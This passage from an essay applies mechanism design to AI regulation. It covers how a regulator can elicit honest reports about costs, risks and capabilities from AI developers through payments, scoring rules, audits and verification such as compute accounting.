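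The regulator could also limit what developers learn. *Posterior Implementation vs Ex-Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) describes an auction with two bidders, each of whom has evidence with two parts. If the auctioneer publishes only the bids, neither bidder regrets its own bid, though it might if it saw all of the other's evidence. However, each bidder has to know the probability distribution of the other's evidence.

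Without payments, the regulator can't respond even to one-dimensional evidence. Feng and colleagues prove this for rules that don't use randomness, if developers' values are at least slightly interdependent and their preferences differ at least slightly. The table shows why, using the values from the training-method example.

| A's result | B's result | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
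| 50 | −20 | 40 | 5 |
| 30 | −20 | 20 | −5 |
| 30 | −80 | −10 | −65 |

Only A's result differs between the first two rows, and A wants the method in both. If the regulator adopted it in only one of them, A would report that row's result whatever its actual result was, so the decision must be the same in both rows. Only B's result differs between the last two rows, and B opposes the method in both, so the decision must be the same there too. The regulator must therefore make the same choice when both developers would gain as when both would lose.

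The median rule for choosing the length of a pause has this problem when developers have private evidence about risk. A developer might want a 3-month pause based on its own evidence but a 9-month pause if it knew what a rival had found, so its best vote depends on what it can infer from the others' votes. Feng and colleagues note that their result need not hold if evidence comes in a few discrete levels, or if the rule is allowed to use lotteries over at least three options.

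### Paying after the results are known

*Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2004) avoids the impossibility of efficiency by delaying the payments. The regulator first collects the developers' evidence and chooses the decision that looks efficient. Developers then find out what the decision was worth to them and report that value. The regulator calculates the payments only after these reports, giving each developer the value that the others reported.

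In the training-method example, A could still get the method adopted by reporting 100 instead of 50. But B would later report a loss of 35, and A would have to pay that instead of 10, leaving A 15 worse off than if it had been honest. The scheme also works when the evidence has several parts, because A would pay for the attacks on B's systems no matter how well it had hidden the danger.

Honesty is still not a dominant strategy. Mezzetti's scheme makes it only an ex post equilibrium, as *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) points out. A's best report depends on whether B will be honest afterwards. B's final report affects only A's payment, so B loses nothing by exaggerating and would have good reason to do so if it wanted to bankrupt A. *A strict ex-post incentive compatible mechanism for interdependent valuations* changes the second stage so that honesty there is strictly better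 than lying if others are honest.

The scheme may also fail to attract volunteers. Kunimoto and Zhang (2020), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values*, give an example with a buyer and a seller where the scheme is efficient but never guarantees that both want to take part.

The main difficulty with catastrophic risks is that developers have to observe their losses and survive them. Suppose B's loss of 35 is a 3.5 percent chance of a $1 billion accident. A would usually pay nothing but would owe $1 billion after an accident. The scheme then works like liability, and it fails in the same way if A can't pay.

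### Scoring forecasts of disaster

A regulator could instead ask each developer for the probability of disaster and pay it according to how accurate the forecast turns out to be. A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to do best by reporting its true belief. The quadratic score, for example, charges a developer

K(x − r)²,

where r is the reported probability, x is 1 if the disaster happens and 0 if it doesn't, and K is the stake. A developer that believes the probability is p but reports r expects to pay K(p − r)² more than if it were honest. This is true whatever its rivals report, so honesty is a dominant strategy for a developer that cares only about its score.

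AI developers also care about what the regulator does with the forecast. Suppose the regulator bans any release with a reported risk above 5 percent, and a developer that believes the risk is 10 percent would gain $100 million from releasing its model. Shading the report to 5 percent costs it

K × (0.10 − 0.05)² = 0.0025K.

The stake has to be at least $40 billion to outweigh a gain of $100 million. The table shows how the required stake depends on the developer's belief.

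| True belief | Cost of reporting 5%, per dollar of stake | Stake needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2025 | $494 million |
| 20% | 0.0225 | $4.4 billion |
| 10% | 0.0025 | $40 billion |
| 6% | 0.0001 | $1 trillion |

As the belief approaches the limit, the required stake grows without bound, so no finite stake makes honesty dominant for every possible belief. But a lie by a developer whose belief is just above the limit does less harm, because the regulator loses little by approving a release with a 5.1 percent risk.

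Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) show in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that the regulator can still separate safe releases from dangerous ones by setting a stricter bar and accepting some dishonesty. With a stake of $160 billion, it would approve only reports of 2.5 percent or less. Understating a 5 percent risk as 2.5 percent costs exactly $100 million, so developers with beliefs between those two figures understate the risk and win approval, while those above 5 percent find doing so too expensive. But the bar can't go below zero, and understating a 5 percent risk as zero costs 0.25 percent of the stake, so this approach still needs a stake of at least $40 billion.

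### Removing the interest in the decision

The stakes are so large because the developer wants a particular decision. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a weather forecaster whose relative owns a banquet hall. The forecaster advises a mayor who will rent the hall if rain is likely. The remedy is to subtract whatever the forecaster gains from the decision from the forecaster's pay. In the AI example, the regulator would charge $100 million for approval. The developer would then care only about its score, so even a small stake would be enough.

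To do this, the regulator has to know what the release is worth to the developer, which is also private. If the regulator knew the value only to within $10 million, charging $100 million would leave the developer with an interest of up to $10 million, and a developer that believed the risk was 10 percent would need a stake of $4 billion to stay honest. In a race, the value also depends on what rivals release.

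Charging for approval may also discourage developers from participating. Boutilier shows that the regulator must guarantee a developer at least as much as it would get from its favorite decision if participation is to be attractive whatever the developer expects to happen without its forecast. Here that means paying the developer $100 million when the regulator bans the release, instead of charging it $100 million for approval. Boutilier recommends choosing forecasters who have little stake in the decision, but the people who know most about an unreleased model usually work for its developer.

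If the regulator knew the value of the release, it would not need forecasts. With a fine of $2 billion after any disaster, a developer would expect to profit from a release worth $100 million only if it believed the risk was below 5 percent. But a developer that valued the release at $400 million would accept a risk of up to 20 percent.

Large stakes cause another problem, because proper scoring rules traditionally assume that forecasters are indifferent to risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a report of 50 percent earns 75 whatever happens. Under a quadratic score with a maximum of 100, a forecaster who believes an event has a 10 percent probability and reports it honestly would earn 99 if the event doesn't happen and 19 if it does. Honesty earns 91 on average, but a cautious forecaster may prefer the certain 75, or a report between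 10 and 50 percent. An AI developer with billions at stake might therefore overstate a small risk. Paying forecasters in lottery tickets for a fixed prize removes this distortion in theory, but a regulator would have trouble explaining to others why a safety regime used a lottery.

### When there is no outcome to score

If the regulator bans a release, nobody finds out whether it would have caused a disaster. If reported disaster risks of 10 percent and 50 percent would both lead to a ban, nobody can later check which report was more accurate. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) notes that an ordinary proper scoring rule doesn't ensure honesty when only the chosen option produces an outcome.

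According to a result by Chen and colleagues, which Lovén and Tarkoma cite, the decision rules that keep forecasters honest in such cases give every option some chance of being chosen. The regulator would therefore sometimes have to release models it considered too dangerous, perhaps one time in a hundred. To keep the expected penalty the same, it would also have to multiply the stake for those releases by 100, from $40 billion to $4 trillion.

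A catastrophe can also make the payment impossible to collect. With a stake of $40 billion, the developer that believes the risk is 10 percent would owe the following amounts.

| Report | If there is no disaster | If there is a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $400 million | $32.4 billion |
| 5% | $100 million | $36.1 billion |

The lie saves $300 million in the likely case of no disaster and costs an extra $3.7 billion in the unlikely case of a disaster. If nobody is left to collect after a disaster, only the saving matters, and the developer does best to report zero risk. A larger stake then makes lying more attractive. The same problem can arise with a disaster that doesn't end civilization. A developer with assets of less than $32.4 billion would lose everything after a disaster with either report, so the extra $3.7 billion wouldn't deter it.

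### Scoring against rivals or nearer events

The regulator could avoid waiting for a disaster by comparing developers' forecasts. If it charged developer A in proportion to the squared difference between A's forecast and developer B's, it could collect the money immediately. But A would then do best to report whatever it expected B to report. If A expected B to report 2 percent, it would report 2 percent even if it believed the risk was 10 percent. Both could report zero, pay nothing and win approval for their releases. Honesty can at most be an equilibrium here, not a dominant strategy, and only if each developer's own belief is a good predictor of the other's honest report.

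*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a different kind of competition, in which forecasters are still scored on actual outcomes but one's gain is another's loss. This discourages them from steering the decision toward an option just to improve their scores. With two forecasters, the honesty result again holds only in equilibrium. With more than two, the theorem covers only equilibria in which no group would gain by deviating together. The method still needs an outcome to score forecasts against, and it doesn't cancel a developer's $100 million interest in a release.

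Scoring forecasts of nearer events is more promising. A regulator could ask a developer for the probability that outside testers will break its model's safeguards within a month. The test results would be known before the release decision, whatever the regulator decided, and everyone would still be around to pay what they owed. Honest reporting would again be a dominant strategy for a developer that cared only about its score, as long as neither it nor its rivals could influence the tests.

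The stakes could also be smaller, because beliefs about common events can differ by more. Suppose the regulator bans releases when the reported chance of a break-in exceeds 50 percent, and a developer believes the chance is 80 percent. Reporting 50 percent instead costs the developer 0.09K, so a stake of $1.1 billion is enough to outweigh a $100 million gain from misreporting. A developer that believed the chance was 51 percent would still need a stake of $1 trillion.

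If a regulator scores a developer on how well it predicts break-ins, the regulator still has to decide for itself how much a break-in adds to the risk of catastrophe. The developer may have private evidence about that link, but the score gives it no reason to share it. Scoring also gives a developer that forecast few break-ins a reason to hide the ones it finds. Hiding them is harder if independent testers run the trial, but the regulator can then base its decision on the test results and doesn't need the developer's forecast.

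## Verifying what developers claim

Most of the impossibility theorems assume that a developer can make any claim about itself and nobody can check it. In practice, a regulator can inspect accounts, data centers and models, which will expose some false claims. With this evidence, a regulator can sometimes make honesty a dominant strategy where payments alone could not.

### How often to check

Suppose a developer gains G from a false claim that goes unnoticed. If an audit exposes the claim, the developer loses the gain and pays a penalty P. With an audit probability of p, a lie brings in (1 − p)G − pP on average, so honesty is at least as good when

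p ≥ G / (G + P).

If the gain is $100 million and the penalty is $1 million (California's cap for one violation), the regulator has to audit 99 percent of claims. With a penalty of $300 million, it has to audit only 25 percent.

In the earlier example, where the regulator reimbursed safety costs, a low-cost developer could gain 3 by claiming high costs, collecting 4 instead of 1. With a penalty of 9, a one-in-four chance of an audit removes the incentive to lie, since 3/(3 + 9) is a quarter. Honesty is then dominant because the gain from lying doesn't depend on what rivals do. In a race it often does, so the audit rate has to be high enough to deter lying when the gain is largest. If a false claim is worth 100 when rivals are cautious and 300 when they go fast, a regulator with a penalty of 300 must audit half of all claims.

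Audits can also miss deficiencies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a deficiency in an inspected control 80 percent of the time. The chance of catching a given deficiency is 32 percent in one audit and 69 percent over three annual audits. To deter a developer that stands to gain 100, the penalty has to be at least 213 with one audit but only 46 with three. The lower figure assumes that the developer gives up its whole gain even if the auditor catches it in the third year, but a developer that used a false claim to release a model early can't give back its lead.

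These calculations assume that the regulator keeps to the audit rate it promises. But if that promise makes every developer honest, audits find nothing and only cost money. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, notes that a costly audit may then no longer benefit whoever ordered it, and that outsiders can hardly tell whether someone is following a policy of random audits.

Suppose the regulator decides case by case, an audit costs 10, and exposing a false claim is worth 50 to the regulator. It will audit only if at least 20 percent of claims are false. In equilibrium, developers lie 20 percent of the time, and the regulator audits just often enough to make them indifferent between lying and telling the truth. If a developer gains 100 from an undetected lie, the regulator audits 99 percent of the time when the penalty is 1 and 25 percent of the time when it is 300. The larger penalty reduces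 the number of audits but not the number of lies. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) recounts this "paradox of penalties" and adds that later work debated whether it holds in repeated and multiplayer settings. A regulator could avoid the paradox by committing to audits in advance, for example with an audit budget fixed by law and a public draw to select which claims to audit.

### Evidence that works in one direction

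Ball and Kattwinkel (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification in Mechanism Design*, study tests that anyone can fail deliberately. In an example they take from Myerson, a good pianist can play badly on purpose, but a bad pianist can't play well. If only one type of participant can pass a test, a designer can reserve a benefit for that type by requiring a pass. The designer can't use the test to reserve a benefit for participants who are unable to pass, because the others would fail on purpose to get it.

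AI developers are in the same position. A regulator that wants to hire a developer whose model can find security holes can ask for a demonstration, which a developer without such a model couldn't give. But the same test won't help a regulator that wants to exempt weak models from an expensive standard, because a developer with a strong model could make it perform badly.

The problem arises because the developer controls the score. In Ball and Kattwinkel's example, the designer could reserve the benefit for the less able type if participants couldn't fail on purpose, even if they could openly refuse the test. This is a reason to give testers direct access to a model instead of relying on results the developer supplies.

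Imperfect tests can still be useful. Ball and Kattwinkel also consider a seller who can partly check which group a buyer belongs to. As the checks improve, the most profitable scheme changes smoothly from one that doesn't use them to one that charges each buyer the full value of the good.

### Partly verifiable claims

*Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) represents evidence as a limit on which types a participant can claim to be. *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) sets out Green and Laffont's best-known example, which has three types. Applied to AI, the types could be developers with weak, medium or strong security. All developers want a license, but the regulator wants to license only those with medium or strong security.

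| Actual security | Can pass as | If the regulator licenses only "strong" claims | If it licenses "medium" and "strong" claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak or medium | No license | Gets a license by claiming "medium" |
| Medium | Medium or strong | Gets a license by claiming "strong" | Gets a license |
| Strong | Strong | Gets a license | Gets a license |

The regulator succeeds by licensing only developers that claim to be strong. Medium developers qualify by exaggerating, but weak ones can't exaggerate enough. For medium developers to be honest, the regulator would have to license developers that claim to be medium, and weak developers would then make that claim and get licensed too. The revelation principle therefore fails here, because the regulator can reach its goal but not with a direct mechanism in which everyone is honest.

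Green and Laffont's *nested range condition* restores the principle. It requires that if a weak developer can pass as medium and a medium one can pass as strong, a weak one can also pass as strong. Singh and Wittman (2001) suggest that this condition may be too restrictive.

Strausz restores the principle without the condition by letting the mechanism specify which evidence must accompany each claim. A medium developer then truthfully reports that it is medium and submits the documents for the strong grade, which a weak developer can't produce. He also shows that if some outcome, such as a large fine, is bad for every type of developer, the regulator can do equally well with rules based only on the submitted evidence, because it can attach that outcome to any submission it wants to discourage. Impossibility proofs that consider only honest direct mechanisms therefore have to let those mechanisms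 specify the required evidence, or they may rule out schemes that work.

Singh and Wittman show that partial verification may also allow efficient trade between a buyer and a seller where it would otherwise be impossible. In the example of a government that pays a developer to delay a release, the extreme case would be an accountant who could establish exactly what the delay costs. The government could then pay that amount whenever the delay was worth more. Every worthwhile delay would happen, and the scheme wouldn't need the $167 million subsidy. But the developer would make no profit from the deal, so it would have little reason to give the accountant access.

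### When silence gives bad news away

A regulator may not need to demand evidence if developers with good results have a reason to publish them. Suppose a model's risk is a whole number from 1 to 10 percent, all equally likely, and its developer can prove the figure. The higher the regulator thinks the risk is, the stricter its rules. If nobody published, it would assume 5.5 percent, so developers with risks of 5 percent or less would publish. The regulator would then assume an average of 8 percent for the rest, so those at 6 and 7 percent would publish too. This continues until only developers at 10 percent have nothing to gain by publishing, and the regulator can infer their risk from their silence.

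This argument assumes that everyone knows the developer has the evidence. Suppose instead that half of all developers have never run the test. Those with results of 7 percent or more can then hide among them by staying silent, and the regulator's best estimate for a silent developer is about 6.4 percent. The argument also weakens if publication is expensive or reveals something useful to rivals. It doesn't work for dangerous capabilities, because a developer that has never demonstrated one may not have it.

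The regulator can make disclosure a dominant strategy by committing in advance to treat any developer that doesn't publish a test result as if it had the worst possible one. If a developer cares only about how the regulator treats it, publishing a result can then never hurt it, whatever its rivals publish. This rule penalizes developers that can't afford the test, since the regulator would treat even their safest models as maximally dangerous.

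Limiting who sees the evidence reduces the harm disclosure does by helping rivals. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) proposes that developers report details of current and upcoming training runs only to governments. They would share information about risks and safeguards with governments, independent experts, and other developers that also contribute information.

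### Choosing which claims to check

Checks cost money, so a regulator will want to limit them. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers an investor who can learn a firm's returns only through a costly audit. All unaudited reports must lead to the same payment, because otherwise the firm would choose the one with the smallest payment. If audits aren't random, the best contract resembles a loan. The firm pays a fixed sum, and the investor audits only when the firm says its returns are too low to pay.

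Similarly, a regulator that compensates developers for a delay could offer each one $20 million without asking any questions and audit only those that claim larger losses. Townsend shows that random audits can work even better. Border and Sobel's *Samurai Accountant* (1987) studies random audits by someone collecting money from a person of unknown wealth, and finds that audits should become less likely as reported wealth rises.

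Checks can replace payments. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies how to give a single good to one of several candidates when a check reveals a candidate's type perfectly. Suppose the regulator has one permit for a large training run and wants to award it to the developer whose run would benefit the public most. Each of three developers knows the public benefit of its own run, which is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $100 million, and a check costs $8 million.

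In the best scheme, the regulator names a favored developer in advance, say Developer A. If neither B nor C claims a benefit of at least $40 million, A gets the permit without a check. Otherwise the regulator checks the highest of the three claims, and the developer who made it gets the permit if the claim is true. The threshold is $40 million because, at that point, giving A the permit unchecked and checking the highest claim are both worth $50 million on average.

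No developer can win by exaggerating, because the regulator would check the claim. A can win without a check, but only when B and C both make low claims, which A's own report doesn't affect. Ben-Porath and colleagues call honesty "almost" dominant because B and C get nothing, whatever they report, if their benefits are below the threshold. Honesty is still dominant if ties are allowed, as long as the regulator sets a suitable rule for what happens after a lie. Ben-Porath and colleagues suggest that the regulator then pick another developer at random, check it, and give it the permit only if it told the truth. This rule also makes honesty dominant in the stricter sense, which requires honesty to do better than lying in some cases.

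In *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Erlanson and Kleiner (2019) prove that any scheme in which honesty is a Bayesian equilibrium has an equivalent in which honesty is an ex post equilibrium, with the same expected cost of checks. If the scheme specifies precisely enough how to treat liars, honesty can also be made a dominant strategy at no extra cost. But they note that this equivalence fails when checks are imperfect or preferences are interdependent. Both conditions are likely in AI.

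The scheme also assumes that developers care only about whether they get the permit. In a race, C may also care which rival gets it, and prefer A to B. Suppose B truthfully claims a benefit of $70 million and C's true benefit is $30 million. If C claims $90 million, the regulator checks C, finds the lie and picks A or B at random. C has halved B's chance of getting the permit without losing anything, so the regulator needs a penalty for false claims after all.

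If the regulator can check claims only after awarding the permit, the size of the penalty matters even without such sabotage. In *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017) find that with few candidates, the best scheme gives the prize to the candidate with the highest claim but limits how high or low claims can be.

### Regulating from noisy tests

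Tests of AI models cover only a sample of their behavior, so a bad model will sometimes pass. Singh and colleagues ask when a regulator can still keep every non-compliant provider out of the market and every compliant one in. Under their scheme, a provider pays a fee to enter and chooses a license whose value depends on the model's test results.

Suppose the fee is 15 and a license is worth 250 to a provider that passes and nothing to one that fails. A non-compliant provider with at most a 6 percent chance of passing expects to earn no more than 15, so it has no reason to enter. A compliant provider with a higher chance expects a profit. The regulator doesn't have to identify the non-compliant providers, because they stay away.

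In their main theorem, Singh and colleagues prove that perfect separation is possible if and only if the *evidence distributions* of non-compliant providers form a closed and convex set. An evidence distribution gives the probability of each possible test result for a provider. The set is convex if every mixture of non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant, and closed if it includes its boundary.

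One direction of the proof follows from averaging. If a provider switches at random between two models, the expected value of any license is an average of its expected values for the two models. So if no license is worth the fee for either model, none is worth the fee for the mixture. The distributions that a scheme keeps out therefore form a convex set. Conversely, if the non-compliant set is closed and convex, the regulator can draw a boundary between it and any compliant distribution, and design a license that is profitable only on the compliant side.

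A checklist with two criteria can fail this condition. Suppose a model passes only if it gives harmful answers to fewer than 10 percent of requests on each of two tests, one on hacking and one on biology.

| | Harmful answers, hacking | Harmful answers, biology | Meets the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 16% | 2% | No |
| Model H | 2% | 16% | No |
| Each request goes to G or H at random | 9% | 9% | Yes |

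No set of licenses can admit the mixture and keep out both G and H. If a license were worth 16 on average to a provider that used the mixture, it would be worth at least 16 either to a provider that used only G or to one that used only H, which is more than the fee of 15.

Whether the mixture is cheating depends on what the regulator wants to prevent. If the regulator wants to limit the average rate of harmful answers, the mixture is as good as a single model that scores 9 percent on both tests. But an attacker who can repeat a request will soon reach the model that is more likely to answer it.

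The regulator could prohibit all mixtures of non-compliant distributions, but this would also exclude a provider with a single model that scores 9 percent on both tests. It could instead set a single limit, such as a total of less than 17 percent across the two tests. G, H and the mixture would all fail with a total of 18 percent, but a model with rates of 0 and 16 percent would pass despite its poor biology result. Singh and colleagues point out that regulators often use checklists, and may be able to enforce each item perfectly on its own but not all of them together.

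In one of three reported experiments, a regulator prohibited three distributions of test results, and a provider mixed them in equal parts. The regulator licensed the provider when it compared the provider's results with each distribution separately. Testing against mixtures as well made entry unprofitable for the provider.

Another experiment used image classifiers that distinguish land birds from waterbirds. In the training data, 95 percent of waterbirds appeared against water, so a classifier could do well by relying on the background. After the regulator used 300 samples to set up its test, the license of a classifier trained to avoid this shortcut grew to the maximum value of 250, while an ordinary classifier couldn't recover its fee of 15. In a simulation of a fairness rule, the scheme kept unfair providers out, but it could also deter some borderline ones because the regulator's measure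 of unfairness was biased.

The bird experiment shows that such licenses can work when errors are common and testing for them is harmless. But a regulator worried about rare catastrophic failures might see none in several hundred samples.

The theorem also considers one provider at a time. Suppose a license is worth 20 to a compliant provider that enters alone but 12 if two rivals also enter. Whether the provider should pay the fee of 15 depends on whether its rivals enter, so entering is not a dominant strategy. Staying out can still be dominant for a non-compliant provider if competition only reduces what it could earn.

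### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Recent American proposals would leave much of the checking to private auditors. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed verification organizations. Connecticut has enacted a pilot program with up to five such organizations, whose certificates would help companies in court. A California bill that would have shielded certified developers from tort liability failed. Under these plans, developers would typically choose and pay their own auditors.

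The audit-rate condition applies to auditors too, so someone has to check their work. Suppose an auditor would lose a $20 million contract by failing a client. If it wrongly passed the client and someone found out, it would lose the contract and also pay a $20 million penalty. The auditor then has a reason to be strict only if the chance of discovery is at least 50 percent.

Bova and colleagues (2024) warn in *Both eyes open* that paying auditors for every unsafe company they catch can backfire. In their model, auditors can't recover the full cost of good detection tools from clients, and companies see how good their auditor is before deciding whether to be safe. If good auditors deter unsafe conduct, they catch nobody and earn no reward, so they have no reason to pay for the tools.

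Bova and colleagues recommend that governments pay every auditor except those that missed unsafe conduct they should have found. If the tools for detecting such conduct cost 1 and the payment is 2, an auditor that buys them makes a profit of 1. An auditor without them makes 2 if nobody notices what it missed and nothing otherwise, so buying the tools is more profitable only if the chance of discovery exceeds 50 percent. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the government therefore still needs a strong monitoring capacity of its own. They also find that rewards for auditors reduce risk less when the market is concentrated around 10 AI companies instead of 50, which is a concern because there are so few frontier developers.

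AI Frontiers favors compulsory liability insurance, because insurers would lose their own money if they underestimated a risk. Insurance works only for losses that insurers can pay. Alternatively, the regulator could assign auditors at random and pay them from a levy on all developers, so that no developer could reward a lenient auditor.

### What outsiders can check

Computing power is probably the easiest thing to verify, because frontier training needs thousands of specialized chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that organizations declare the large clusters they own or use and what they use them for. Inspectors would check that the declared uses follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses.

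*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes *compute accounting*, a way to rule out undeclared uses within known data centers. Secure hardware issues a receipt for each job, and the developer shows that the receipts add up to the data centers' full capacity. If the capacity is 10²⁷ operations a month and the receipts cover 98 percent of it, the developer could have hidden at most 2 × 10²⁵ operations of training that month. The receipts can preserve the developer's privacy, but the method doesn't cover data centers that inspectors don't know about.

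Capability is harder to verify. Testers can show that a model has a skill, but if the model fails a test, they may not know whether it lacks the skill or the developer has hidden it. A developer may also have a stronger model that it hasn't disclosed. Inspectors can use records of computing power to detect a large training run, but not to determine exactly what the resulting model can do.

Inspectors can check some kinds of safety effort by comparing what a developer does with what it promised. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. An international body would approve a developer's safety case, and inspectors would check that training followed the approved plan, for example by rerunning parts of the training. In June 2025, most of the necessary technology was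 not yet mature, so quick verification would have required extensive access, such as letting inspectors read the developer's code.

Even with full access, inspectors can measure the quantity of safety work more easily than its value. If a rule reserved 25 percent of computing power for safety research, they could count the computing hours, but they might not be able to tell whether a project would make models safer or mainly more capable.

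The table shows how far such checks reach into the three parts of a developer's type.

| Part of the type | What outsiders can check | What remains private |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Computing power used, skills a model demonstrates | Skills the developer hides, undisclosed models |
| Cost of being safe | Spending on staff, computing time and security | Sales and market position lost through caution |
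| Beliefs about risk | Test results, incident reports and internal documents | How the developer weighs the evidence |

The cost of caution is hard to verify because it depends on what would have happened without it. An accountant can confirm what a developer spent on testing, but not how many customers it would have won by releasing a model three months earlier. A developer's beliefs about risk are even harder to verify. Inspectors can obtain every test result and still not know whether the developer thinks the chance of disaster is 3 percent or 12 percent.

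## Settling for less than dominance

A regulator that needs to know what caution costs a developer, or how likely the developer thinks a disaster is, still has to ask the developer. If honesty must be a dominant strategy, the regulator generally can't have both efficient decisions and a balanced budget. It can have both if honesty only has to be a Bayesian equilibrium, meaning that each developer does best on average by being honest when the others are honest. But the regulator then has to know what developers believe about one another.

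### Payments based on averages

In the late 1970s, Kenneth Arrow and, separately, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found payments that do this. A Groves payment gives a developer the value that the others report for the chosen decision. Their version gives it the average value that the others can expect, given the developer's own report. Call this average Eᵢ for developer i. With n developers whose types are independent, the transfer to developer i is

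tᵢ = Eᵢ − (sum of the other developers' E's) / (n − 1).

If the others are honest, Eᵢ equals their expected value from the decision. Developer i's expected payoff is then the expected total value for the whole group, minus a sum that its report can't affect. The regulator chooses the decision with the largest total, so developer i does best by reporting honestly. The budget balances because each developer i receives Eᵢ, and the other n − 1 developers each pay Eᵢ/(n − 1).

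Suppose the security standard from the earlier example is worth either 60 or 35 to A, −30 or 0 to B, and −10 or 0 to C, in millions of dollars. Each party's two values are equally likely, and the parties' values are independent. The regulator rejects the standard only if the parties report 35, −30 and −10.

| Developer | Report | Average value to the other two (E) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | −20 |
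| A | 35 | −10 |
| B | −30 | 36.25 |
| B | 0 | 42.5 |
| C | −10 | 31.25 |
| C | 0 | 32.5 |

If the true values are 60, −30 and −10, A pays $53.8 million, B receives $30.6 million and C receives $23.1 million. All three are better off, and the group keeps its whole gain of $20 million.

To calculate the E's, the regulator has to know the probability of every type, and developers have to agree with those probabilities. By claiming 0 instead of −30, B collects an extra $6.25 million. The false claim hurts B only if A reports 35 and C reports −10, because the standard then passes and costs B $30 million. If B thinks there is a 25 percent chance of those reports, it expects to lose $7.5 million and stays honest. But if B thinks A's value is only 40 percent likely to be 35, the chance of both reports falls to 20 percent and the expected loss to $6 million, so B does better to lie. It would also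 lie if it expected A to claim 60 regardless of the truth, so honesty isn't a dominant strategy.

Developers may also be unwilling to participate. If the standard is worth only 35 to A, A expects to lose $19.4 million under these payments and would stay out if it could. *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) explains that participants may all be willing to accept such a scheme before they know their own types, but not all of them will be afterwards. An AI agreement of this kind would have to bind developers before they learned what safety would cost them.

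Hellwig also extends the payments to cases in which an unknown factor affects everyone. For AI, this factor might be how hard it is to make the next generation of models safe. The regulator calculates the payments for each possible state of the factor and averages them. The budget still balances, but the regulator has to know how likely each state is. Hellwig proves that with more than two participants, no scheme that treats them alike can be efficient, balance the budget, and keep honesty an equilibrium whatever those probabilities are.

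### Bets on a rival's report

If developers' types are correlated, a regulator can in theory do even better. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that the regulator can check each developer's report against the others', so it doesn't have to pay anyone extra for honesty.

Suppose a delay costs each of two developers either $10 million or $30 million, and the regulator compensates each for the cost it reports. A low-cost developer could gain $20 million by claiming high costs. Suppose each developer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its rival's cost matches its own. The regulator attaches a bet to every claim of high costs. The developer wins $6.7 million if its rival also claims high costs and loses $26.7 million if the rival claims low costs. A developer with high costs expects to break even on this bet, while one with low costs expects to lose $20 million, which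 cancels its gain from lying.

The bets have to be larger if the correlation is weaker.

| Chance that the rival has the same cost | Amount won | Amount lost |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $6.7 million | $26.7 million |
| 60% | $40 million | $60 million |
| 51% | $490 million | $510 million |

A small error in the regulator's estimate can ruin the scheme. If the regulator designs the bet for an 80 percent chance but developers think the chance is 70 percent, a high-cost developer expects to lose $3.3 million and won't take part, while a low-cost developer can gain $3.3 million by lying. Even with the right estimate, the scheme has another equilibrium in which both developers always claim high costs and win their bets.

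According to Hellwig, researchers have shown that the conditions for such schemes hold in most models, in a topological sense of "most". But he calls the schemes "highly nonrobust", and says it is an open question whether they can balance the budget every time in his setting while keeping everyone willing to take part. The AI industry is poorly suited to them, because it has few developers and changes too fast for a regulator to estimate how the developers' costs are correlated.

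### What dominance costs on average

In simpler settings, a regulator can insist on dominance and lose nothing on average. In *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*, Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues extend a result that Manelli and Vincent proved for auctions in 2010. They assume that payoffs are linear and that each participant's type is a single private number, independent of the others' types. Under these assumptions, any mechanism in which honesty is a Bayesian equilibrium can be replaced by one in which honesty is a dominant strategy, without changing any type's expected payoff or the expected total value.

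They illustrate this with an auction between two bidders, each equally likely to place a low or a high value on the item. If the bidders are developers and the item is a permit, the table shows a given developer's chance of getting it under the original rule.

| Developer's report | Rival reports low | Rival reports high | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| High | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |

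A higher report doesn't reduce a developer's average chance, so honesty can be a Bayesian equilibrium. But if the rival reports low, a higher report cuts the chance from 1/2 to 1/4, and no payments can make honesty dominant under a rule where that happens. Replacing every entry with 3/8 solves this, because the averages stay the same and a developer's report no longer affects its chance.

The equivalence covers average payments, not the payments in each case. In the security example, the regulator can use Groves payments and choose a fixed h for each developer so that every type expects the same transfer as before. Honesty becomes dominant, and the transfers to the three developers add up to

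2S − 56.25,

where S is the total value of the decision. This averages zero, but the regulator collects $56.25 million when it rejects the standard and pays out $63.75 million when the standard is worth $60 million to the group.

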